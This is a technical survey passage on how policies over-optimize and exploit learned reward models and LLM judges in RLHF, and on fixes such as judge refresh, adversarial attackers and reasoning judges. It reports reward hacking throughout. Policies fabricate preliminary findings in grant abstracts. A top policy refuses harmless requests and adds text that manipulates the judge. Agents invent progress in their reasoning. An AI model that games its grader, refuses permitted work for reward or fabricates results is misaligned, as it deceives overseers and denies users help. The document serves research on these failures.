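A developer can correct a judge's grading errors more directly by retraining the judge. If a policy has learned to earn credit with general remarks, the developer can use labelled examples of those remarks to train the judge to stop crediting them. One round of retraining is rarely enough, because it changes which responses earn the most reward, and the policy then learns to produce those.

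### Why a fixed judge grows less reliable

Gao and colleagues traced most over-optimization to policies moving towards responses that the judge's training data did not cover. The judge also tends to be least accurate on the responses it scores highest, and training makes those responses more common. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which a reward model predicted human preferences less well as its scores for the two responses rose. The Anthropic team blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the training data and began collecting new comparisons in rounds.

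A rough calculation shows why new responses are so useful. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of overrated response once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so it has only an 18% chance of including at least one example. If training raises the rate to 20%, another 1,000 comparisons from the current policy would include about 400.

### The refresh loop

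Refreshing a judge during training takes five steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Among the responses the judge scores highest, look for suspect ones, such as those that a second judge scores much lower.
3. Get new labels for the suspect responses and for some ordinary ones.
4. Retrain the judge on the new labels, with or without the old ones.
5. Resume training the policy, either from its current weights or from the starting model, and return to step 1 after a set number of training steps.

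The second step saves labelling effort, but disagreement between judges is a useful warning only when it is large. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with a gold judge's scores. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so disagreement barely predicted quality, but it was −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to make the two models disagree.

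Repeatedly retraining the judge as the policy changes is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, call a judge stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy optimized against it would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining has been proven to converge to a stable judge under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

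### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop on small models, using the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts using the latest policy, trained a new reward model from the same base model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

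With all the old comparisons kept and the policy restarted each round, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Most configurations improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained in all of them.

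Keeping every old comparison worked better than using only the newest ones, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Much of this advantage probably came from the amount of data, since the judge had four times as many comparisons by the last round. Drawing a fixed number of comparisons from all the rounds worked only slightly better than using the newest alone. A judge trained only on the newest comparisons still lasted much longer than the first-round judge, which had the same number of labels, so comparisons between the current policy's responses were more useful than comparisons between the starting model's.

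Keeping old data may also prevent old exploits from returning. Suppose the first judge overrates long answers, so the first policy learns to pad. The second judge learns to mark padding down but still overrates flattery, so the second policy writes short, flattering answers. A third judge trained only on those answers has no examples of padding, so it may overrate long answers again. Wolf and colleagues measured overall gold scores and did not track individual exploits, so an old exploit could have returned while the judge improved in other ways.

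Restarting the policy from the original model each round also helped. With comparisons drawn from all rounds, restarted policies improved each round. Policies that continued from their latest weights over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their output had also become less varied, which left the optimizer fewer alternatives to reinforce.

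The researchers also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Policies trained this way improved steadily, but the worst runs could not recover. Restarting discards what the policy has learned and limits how far it can improve in a single round.

This experiment didn't compare refresh schedules, but badly over-optimized policies were hard to recover. A developer who wants to continue from the current weights should therefore refresh the judge before the gold score falls far.

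### Who supplies the labels

As in the study by Coste and colleagues, the gold judge in this experiment both labelled the comparisons and graded the policies. The narrowing gap therefore shows only that the reward models came to match the gold judge more closely. Retraining can remove errors that the labeller does not make, but it does not remove the labeller's own biases, and the reward models reproduce those biases more closely as they come to match the labeller.

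A developer who uses a model for labelling should therefore check the policy with something other than that model, preferably people or a program. But people also pass on their own preferences, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they rewarded evasive answers.

### Training an attacker to find the judge's errors

Bukharin and colleagues look for the judge's errors before they train the real policy. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate attacker to write responses that the target judge scores highly and a second judge scores very low. With r₁ for the target judge's score and r₂ for the second judge's, the attacker's reward is

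r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ > T

r₁ − C, otherwise

T is the average score that the target judge gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second judge counts for much more than a very high score from the first. The constant C makes any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it.

A filter keeps only responses that pass the threshold and on which the judges disagree unusually strongly. The researchers pair each one with an ordinary response, label the ordinary response as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They then retrain the judge from scratch and attack the new version. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

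The method also found errors in three leading published reward models. Human annotators judged the attacker's response worse than the alternative in 100% of sampled pairs for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion and 79% for the 340-billion. Each model had its own weakness, such as overlooking meaningless text in the middle of a long answer.

Language models were less dependable labellers than the human annotators. On attacks against the 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1 agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 71% of pairs, and Llama 405B in only 24%. The researchers counted a model's preference only if it held when they swapped the order of the responses, so some of the remaining pairs may be ties rather than mistakes. Still, a developer who used Llama to label these pairs would have missed most of the errors that the human annotators saw.

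In training with real preference data, policies improved for about 80 steps with an ordinary judge and for two to three times as many with the hardened judge. In a separate experiment with a gold judge, the policy's best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards.

The whole process took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Each of the two attack rounds took 192 processor-hours to train the attacker and 32 to retrain the judge. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacker's responses were too similar.

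With this method, old exploits should be less likely to return because the judge's training data keeps the examples from earlier rounds. Each round also trains a new attacker, which could rediscover an old exploit if it still worked. But the attacker gets little reward for a response that fools both judges, so these exploits can survive every round. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it is more worrying given Eisenstein and colleagues' findings on shared errors.

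### Updating the judge at every training step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the judge throughout training instead of in rounds. The judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that checks each solution to a mathematics problem against a reference answer. Each training step updates the policy with GRPO, using the judge's scores, and then updates the judge on pairs of solutions.

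Each training pair starts with a correct solution, which a program called Math-Verify finds among the policy's latest responses. An assistant language model rewrites the solution to end in a wrong answer, and the judge learns to score the original higher. If the policy has started adding a phrase that the judge overrates, the phrase may appear in both versions, and the judge then learns that the phrase is not a sign of a correct answer.

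Math-Verify suits the first task because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct. It is less suited to the second task, confirming that the rewritten solution is wrong, because 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected in the same test were correct, usually in a format it could not read. The error rate should be lower in this method, since the assistant is told to write a wrong answer, but some pairs may still teach the judge to reject a correct solution.

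Hong and colleagues trained two small policies and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Judge updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed judge, which does not match the five scores beside it. By either figure, the policy ended up far worse than before training, while its reward rose nearly to the maximum. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

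The judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was 89.4% before the policy's training and stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates. The updates prevented a collapse while barely changing this accuracy, which again shows that the usual measure of a judge's quality is a poor guide to how well the judge resists gaming.

The experiment is good evidence that updating the judge with reliable labels can prevent reward hacking, but weaker evidence that a developer needs a judge here, because Math-Verify alone did nearly as well. The method has no reliable source of correct examples for tasks without a known answer, where a judge is most useful.

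The method also skips a problem when it can't make a valid pair. If an exploit has spread so far that none of the policy's solutions to a problem is correct, that problem no longer helps correct the judge. Updating the judge at every step probably makes this rare by catching exploits early. However, the judge trains only on pairs from the current batch, and the researchers did not test whether it still recognized earlier exploits.

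### Learning to tell reference answers from generated ones

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a method that trains the judge without quality labels. The developer supplies a collection of good answers, and the judge learns to estimate the probability that an answer comes from this collection rather than from the current policy. That probability is the policy's reward. The judge's training labels record only where each answer came from, which the developer always knows.

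If the judge sees equal numbers of both kinds of answer, its best possible estimate is

p / (p + g)

where p is how common an answer is among the references and g is how common it is in the policy's output. The same formula applies to a single feature if the judge has nothing else to go on. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10% of reference answers but 40% of generated ones. An answer with the phrase earns 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and an answer without it earns 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The policy therefore loses reward by overusing the phrase, and the pressure disappears when the proportions match. A fixed judge that liked the phrase would keep rewarding it.

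The researchers first tested the method on three tasks with checkable answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target (Countdown), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. In the RAL runs, they used the exact checks only for evaluation. The small judges in the table are the same size as the policy, and the large ones have 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks.

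| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check as the reward | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| RAL, small judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, large judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat training on the exact check. But the researchers trained RAL for longer than the exact-check runs and picked each method's best result on the evaluation set. On molecular formulas, fine-tuning on the reference answers beat both kinds of reinforcement learning. Multiplication and molecular formulas also have only one right answer, so resembling the reference is the same as being correct.

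In a test of open-ended writing, the team asked a policy for research abstracts and used only biomedical abstracts as references. With a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in oysters. With a judge trained alongside it, the policy learned to write biomedical abstracts, and they stayed varied. The comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the judge, because the two judges were different models and Haiku gave a yes-or-no reward based on pairs of abstracts.

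In the largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy learned to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. Biomedical experts chose wrongly 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Their error rate was 44% before training and 21% to 37% for abstracts from three frontier models. Five language models were harder to fool, but their error rate still rose to 35%, from at most 4%.

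An abstract can be convincing without being honest or useful. Real proposals often report preliminary findings, so the policy, which was given only a title, learned to make some up. In one published example, it claims that a new treatment outperformed a leading experimental drug in mice. That abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human experts who saw it. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real results, which would at least let the judge check the claims against them.

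Training the policy to resemble the reference answers also limits how good it can become. Suppose 30% of the reference answers contain a common mistake and only 10% of the policy's answers do. By the formula above, an answer with the mistake scores 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and an answer without it scores 0.7/1.6, about 0.44. This rewards the policy for making the mistake more often. An excellent answer of a kind that never appears among the references would score almost nothing.

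The grant experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether old exploits return. Its judge also trained on a random sample of the policy's output from the last 500 batches. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the policy found new ways to fool it, but its accuracy on older ones stayed high. This suggests it could still detect earlier exploits, at least recent ones. The researchers did not report a run without the stored examples. Exploits older than 500 batches were also no longer in the store, so the judge could have forgotten those.

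Training two models against each other can also be unstable. If the judge becomes too good, every generated answer scores near zero and the policy has little to learn from. RAL therefore skips judge updates when the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold. In the grant experiment, the reward came from a slowly changing average of the judge's weights, to keep the reward from shifting suddenly. The share of evaluators that the policy fooled still fluctuated considerably during training.

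### Training a new policy on the finished judge

A judge retrained alongside a policy may keep that policy in check by correcting whatever the policy is doing at the time, without learning what a good response is. McKinney and colleagues test for this by freezing the finished reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring the new policy's true performance. They call poor performance a relearning failure.

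The researchers ran the test on simulated tasks where the true reward is known, not on language models. In one task, a robot learns to run. They varied how long the first policy trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million time steps, and kept the number of labelled comparisons the same. Longer training between rounds of labelling made the first policy better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward models did worse.

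The researchers explain that a better first policy produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons contain few poor or middling ones. The reward model then learns to rank good runs against each other but gives little guidance to a policy early in training. This is another reason to refresh the judge early and keep old data, since early responses cover behaviour that a later policy no longer shows.

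In another task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave locations there very high scores. The first policy never found these errors, but some new policies did and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models eliminated the failures without changing the first policy's performance, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the improvement.

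For language models, restarting the policy in each round is a milder version of this test. Wolf and colleagues restarted from an already fine-tuned model, so their policies did not have to learn from scratch. The judge's newest data came from a different policy, but the restarted policies still improved from round to round. Bukharin and colleagues likewise trained their final policies on a judge that they had hardened with a separate attacker. Hong and colleagues and Bou and colleagues report results only for the policies trained alongside their judges. A developer who wants to reuse such a judge for the next model should first freeze it, train a small policy on it, and check whether the policy's scores from a gold judge decline.

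## Judges that reason or write a critique before scoring

A judge may catch more errors by itself if it works through a response before scoring it, whereas retraining corrects errors that a person or a program has already found. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. One costs $10 a month, and the other two normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. A proposed solution overlooks the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and puts his savings at $42 instead of $34. An ordinary reward model gave this solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. A judge that first checked it line by line found the mistake and gave it 0.15%.

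An ordinary reward model has to produce its score in a single pass through the network. A judge that writes before scoring runs the network again for every token, and each pass can use what it has already written. It can therefore work out the price of the bundle before deciding whether the solution got it right.

### A critique followed by a score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, added a critique to an otherwise ordinary reward model. Their model, CLoud, has one output layer that writes text and another that produces the reward. It reads the prompt and the response, writes a critique, and then computes the reward from all three. Training takes three steps:

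1. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, critiques the responses in a set of preference pairs, and the researchers fine-tune CLoud to write similar critiques.
2. CLoud writes its own critiques of the same responses, which replace the larger model's.
3. The researchers train the reward layer on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, while CLoud keeps practising critiques.

CLoud judges write a critique before scoring a response. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points for the judge with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for the one with 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the judges chose the best of 16 responses, where the win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively. Llama 3.1 405B decided those win rates and also wrote the critiques that CLoud was trained to imitate, so part of the gain may come from that imitation.

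When the researchers skipped the second step, the win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, to below those of the ordinary reward model. Without that step, the reward layer was trained on the larger model's critiques but had to score responses using CLoud's own.

### Averaging sampled verdicts

GenRM, the judge that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues built, has no reward layer. It answers yes or no to the question of whether a solution is correct, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes". The reasoning version writes a step-by-step check first. Each sampled check can turn out differently, so the researchers draw K of them, usually 32, and average the results:

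score = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K

where p₁ is the probability of "yes" after the first check, and so on.

Suppose a judge checks a wrong solution five times and puts the probability that it is correct at 0.95, 0.94, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. Five checks of a correct solution give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10. The averages are 0.40 and 0.80, so the correct solution wins. With only one check of each, the wrong solution would win in 2 of the 25 possible pairings.

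Such accidents matter more in a search over many candidates. If a single check accepts a wrong solution 10% of the time, a judge that checks 32 wrong solutions once each has a 97% chance of accepting at least one. If it takes the majority verdict of five independent checks on each solution, the chance falls to 24%. But sampling removes only errors that vary from one check to the next. If a policy finds a kind of wrong response that 60% of checks accept, voting makes the error more likely, because a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time.

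The researchers trained GenRM on checks written by another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. This filter was not enough, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so they also showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote the checks. GenRM never saw these solutions.

GenRM performed about as well as an ordinary reward model when it answered without reasoning, so its advantage came from the written checks rather than the yes-or-no format. After training only on school mathematics, the reasoning version picked a correct solution from 32 candidates on 53.5% of abstract algebra questions, compared with 50% for the ordinary reward model. A single solution, with no judge choosing among candidates, was correct on 37.9%. On elementary mathematics, the two judges were only half a percentage point apart.

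On competition problems, GenRM needed 5 candidates to match what the ordinary reward model achieved with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. But it wrote 32 checks for each candidate, or 160 in total.

### A judge that writes its own criteria

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek that in effect writes a small rubric for each prompt. The judge reads the prompt and one or more responses, writes principles suited to them, critiques each response against those principles, and grades it from 1 to 10.

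A model may not write useful principles without training. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions went from 76.1% to 75.9%. It reached 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right verdict on the same question. That filter requires knowing the right verdict, so a developer could use it to prepare training data but not to grade new responses.

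The DeepSeek team first fine-tuned the judge on its own correct judgments, leaving out questions it always got right. For hard questions, they sometimes told the judge which response was best and asked it to produce the judgment. Some of the resulting critiques skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The team then trained the judge using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for giving the best response the highest grade and −1 otherwise.

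The judge can also grade the same responses several times, with new principles each time, and add up the grades. If it grades them 32 times, each response's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties become less common. A separate reward model estimates whether each set of principles and critiques is sound, and these estimates guide how the grades are combined.

### Training on comparisons with known answers

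In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of responses without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with a wrong answer. For 17,000 everyday requests, a model slightly altered the request, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse response to the original. This saves money on labelling, but it may teach a judge to spot answers to the wrong question better than it teaches subtler differences in quality.

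The judge writes its reasoning, then picks a response. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the better one and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the whole text, including the reasoning before the verdict.

Judges that compare two responses often change their verdict when the responses swap places. The 8-billion-parameter J1 judge did so on 36.8% of PPE's pairs with known correct answers. A stricter reward, given only when the verdict was right in both orders, reduced this to 28.7%. Another J1 judge grades one response at a time and was rewarded in training when the better response of a pair got the higher grade. This judge cannot favour a position, and it gave equal grades to only 9.4% of the pairs. It also suits GRPO better, because a policy in training needs a score for each response.

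Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, have the judge decide first what kind of question it faces. If the question requires reasoning, as in mathematics or programming, the judge solves it and compares the responses with its own solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the choice of criteria and applies them. The judge learns this format from about 8,700 examples by stronger models, and then trains with GRPO on

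reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 otherwise

with a KL penalty.

Giving a judge a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict should make almost no difference in GRPO, which ignores the offset and scale of the rewards. But when Whitehouse and colleagues made this change to J1, its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. These benchmarks have only 205 and 350 pairs, so differences of a few points between judges may be due to chance.

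Neither J1 nor RM-R1 checks the judge's reasoning during reinforcement learning, so a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason earns the full reward.

### Accuracy on fixed tests

The table compares the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge with the model it started from, Llama 3.3 70B. On the last two benchmarks, a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders.

| Benchmark | Before training | J1 |
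|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| PPE, pairs with known correct answers | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 69.3% |

J1 improved a lot where one response is demonstrably better, but hardly at all on people's preferences. RM-R1 shows a similar tendency. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored higher than the best ordinary reward model in the study on RM-Bench (79.1% to 70.9%) but lower on RewardBench (91.4% to 95.1%). A version built on a model that could already reason scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where the best earlier judge scored 73%.

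DeepSeek's results are mixed too. Its reasoning judge beat an ordinary DeepSeek reward model of the same size on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%) and on the RMB benchmark (69.0% to 57.9%). But it lost on PPE (62.2% to 67.5%), and taking a guided vote over 32 samples raised its score only to 65.2%. Reasoning therefore seems most useful where the judge can work out the right answer.

These results are now dated. The best of Kohli's prompted judges scored 95.5% on RewardBench without any training as a judge, which leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark.

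### The cost of each judged response

An ordinary reward model scores a response without generating any text, whereas J1 generated about 500 tokens to compare two responses and 300 to 400 to grade one. At that rate, a small training run with 76,800 responses would need about 27 million tokens of reasoning if the judge graded each response once, and about 860 million if it graded each one 32 times.

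Comparing every pair of responses takes more tokens than grading each response separately. A group of eight has 28 pairs, which take 14,000 tokens to compare, while grading the eight separately takes about 2,800. The judge also has to write its tokens one after another, so long reasoning delays each training step unless the developer adds machines.

Extra samples add little accuracy. Going from one sample to 32 raised J1's overall accuracy on PPE from 69.6% to 70.4% for the 70-billion-parameter model, and from 59.8% to 61.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging over several critiques improved CLoud's accuracy on reasoning questions by at most 0.7 points. Shortening the reasoning is riskier than taking fewer samples, since Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges needed high reasoning effort to be effective in policy training.

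### Retraining a judge to reject empty answers

A judge that does well on accuracy tests can still fail on strange responses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found that judges often mark a response with no answer as correct, even when they have been given the correct answer. They discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them.

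To train a more resistant judge, the researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing collection of 160,000 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original collection, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. The resulting judge, Master-RM, answers yes or no without reasoning.

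The researchers then tested judges on ten empty responses, none of which appeared in the added training data. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate over five sets of questions, and its highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
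| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the original collection | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the fragments added (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary graded answers, which reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The fragments mattered more for the worst case. They did not make the judge too strict. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the untrained model and 0.91 for the model trained without them.

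However, the ten test responses are all similar in kind. The researchers note that cues at the end of a response, such as signs of self-checking, might also mislead a judge, but leave these to future work.

### When reasoning makes a judge easier to fool

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also had two untrained judges reason before answering, and took a majority vote over five samples. The table shows the share of empty responses the judges accepted.

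| Questions | 72B, direct | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 34.6% |
| General reasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 54.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
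| All | 66.8% | 50.9% | 12.6% | 40.4% |

Reasoning helped the larger judge on average but more than tripled the smaller judge's error rate. A likely explanation is that when a judge can solve the problem, it compares its own solution with the reference answer, finds that they match, and marks the response correct without properly checking it. This would explain why the smaller judge became so much worse on school mathematics, which it can usually solve, but hardly changed on the hardest problems. Voting would then increase the error rate further, because most of the sampled verdicts share the mistake. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it cannot separate their effects.

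*Gaming the Judge* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning. It tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, using records in which the agent's own reasoning misrepresents what happened. Longer judge reasoning and more samples made judges more resistant when the manipulation was only stylistic, but helped much less when the agent's reasoning invented progress. Reasoning can help a judge dismiss a confident tone, but it can't reveal an invented result if nothing else in the record contradicts it.

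### Critiques that defend a wrong verdict

A critique improves a verdict only if the verdict depends on it. A judge may choose a verdict based on a superficial feature and then write a critique to support it. Some training methods could encourage this. The stronger models that wrote RM-R1's training examples were given the right verdict and had to justify it, and DeepSeek's judge wrote some of its thinnest critiques when it had been given the answer.

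*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) gives some evidence of the problem. Judges reliably repeated their verdicts when asked again in neutral terms, but often reversed them when someone challenged the decision, especially someone claiming authority. The study lists "low-overlap rationalization" as one mechanism behind the reversals, which suggests that the judge's new justification shared little with the old one. The reversals also reduced agreement with human preferences, so the judges were not just correcting their mistakes.

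A policy in training normally cannot argue with the judge after the verdict, so this exact failure would not arise. The result still matters for sampling, because 32 critiques that all reach the same verdict show only that the judge is consistent. A different framing of the same response might change all 32 verdicts.

### What the judge gets to see

Withholding the question from a judge can protect it better than having it reason. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed the 72-billion-parameter judge only the response and the reference answer, its error rate on empty responses fell from 87.6% to 0% on school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Without the question, the judge cannot solve the problem itself and has to compare the two answers. On general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the researchers caution that answers to these questions often make no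 sense without the question.

Developers also have to decide whether the judge should see the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final response. In *Gaming the Judge*, manipulation reversed up to 30–40% fewer verdicts when the judge couldn't see the agent's reasoning or was strongly warned about manipulation. But the share of genuine successes that the judges recognized also fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The study concludes that these measures mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from fake.

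Another reason to hide the chain of thought during training is that developers read it to detect misbehaviour, and a policy rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out anything suspicious. OpenAI tries to keep its graders from scoring chains of thought for this reason, but it found that they had done so during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI's analysis left it less worried about these incidents, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make chains of thought less useful for monitoring.

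## What a policy learns when a reasoning judge trains it

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested how reasoning judges hold up when a policy optimizes against them for hundreds of steps, which accuracy on fixed tests does not show. They trained the same policies with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The policies trained with reasoning judges did far better under a gold judge. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the best of these policies had learned to fool the gold judge too.

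### Small judges that imitate a large one

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues. Its gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the results to make smaller judges. They chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its reasoning is visible, so the smaller judges could learn from it as well as from the grades.

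The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a grade directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and grade. They then trained with GRPO on

reward = 1 − (judge's grade − gold grade)² / 81

with a reward of −1 for an invalid grade. A judge that is three points off still earns 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. After imitation alone, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the text never stopped, and GRPO reduced this to less than 1%. Most of the judges' skill at grading therefore came from imitating the gold judge.

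The policies started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen, and the gold judge graded their responses to 1,000 other prompts. In a preliminary experiment, policies wrote responses designed to manipulate the judge, so the researchers added a warning about such responses to the judges' instructions.

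### Gold scores with and without reasoning

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most of these policies reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally led to a higher peak, but even the judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

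Wang found that judge size had a similar effect in school mathematics. The smallest policy fooled Qwen judges with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters much sooner and more deeply than it fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge. Onset came at about step 14 for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and step 17 for the 3-billion-parameter judge, with depths of 0.98 and 0.82. But even the largest of the three went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%.

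Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached almost the maximum score from the training judge, but their gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. Reasoning helped the 1.7-billion-parameter judge less. Its policy reached a higher peak gold score and hacked less severely than the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but its gold score still declined.

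### How the best policy earned its score

The most successful policy trained on single grades was Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. It refused requests it had no reason to refuse and added text aimed at the judge. The researchers read about 100 of its responses and found the same method throughout. In one published example, it refuses a user's request for an essay on personal habits. The gold judge reasons that the refusal was correct, finds nothing manipulative in the response, and gives it a 9.

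Liu and colleagues tried to correct the gold judge by changing the format, content and structure of its instructions and adding rules that targeted this pattern. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads. The gold judge still did not detect the deception.

The two-judge test that Yang and colleagues use would not have raised an alarm here, because both scores rose.

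The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard uses a different judge and different prompts from the training setup, and it compares responses instead of grading them. The table gives scores corrected for style, including those of a second Llama policy, which the researchers trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses.

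| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, judge that grades single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |

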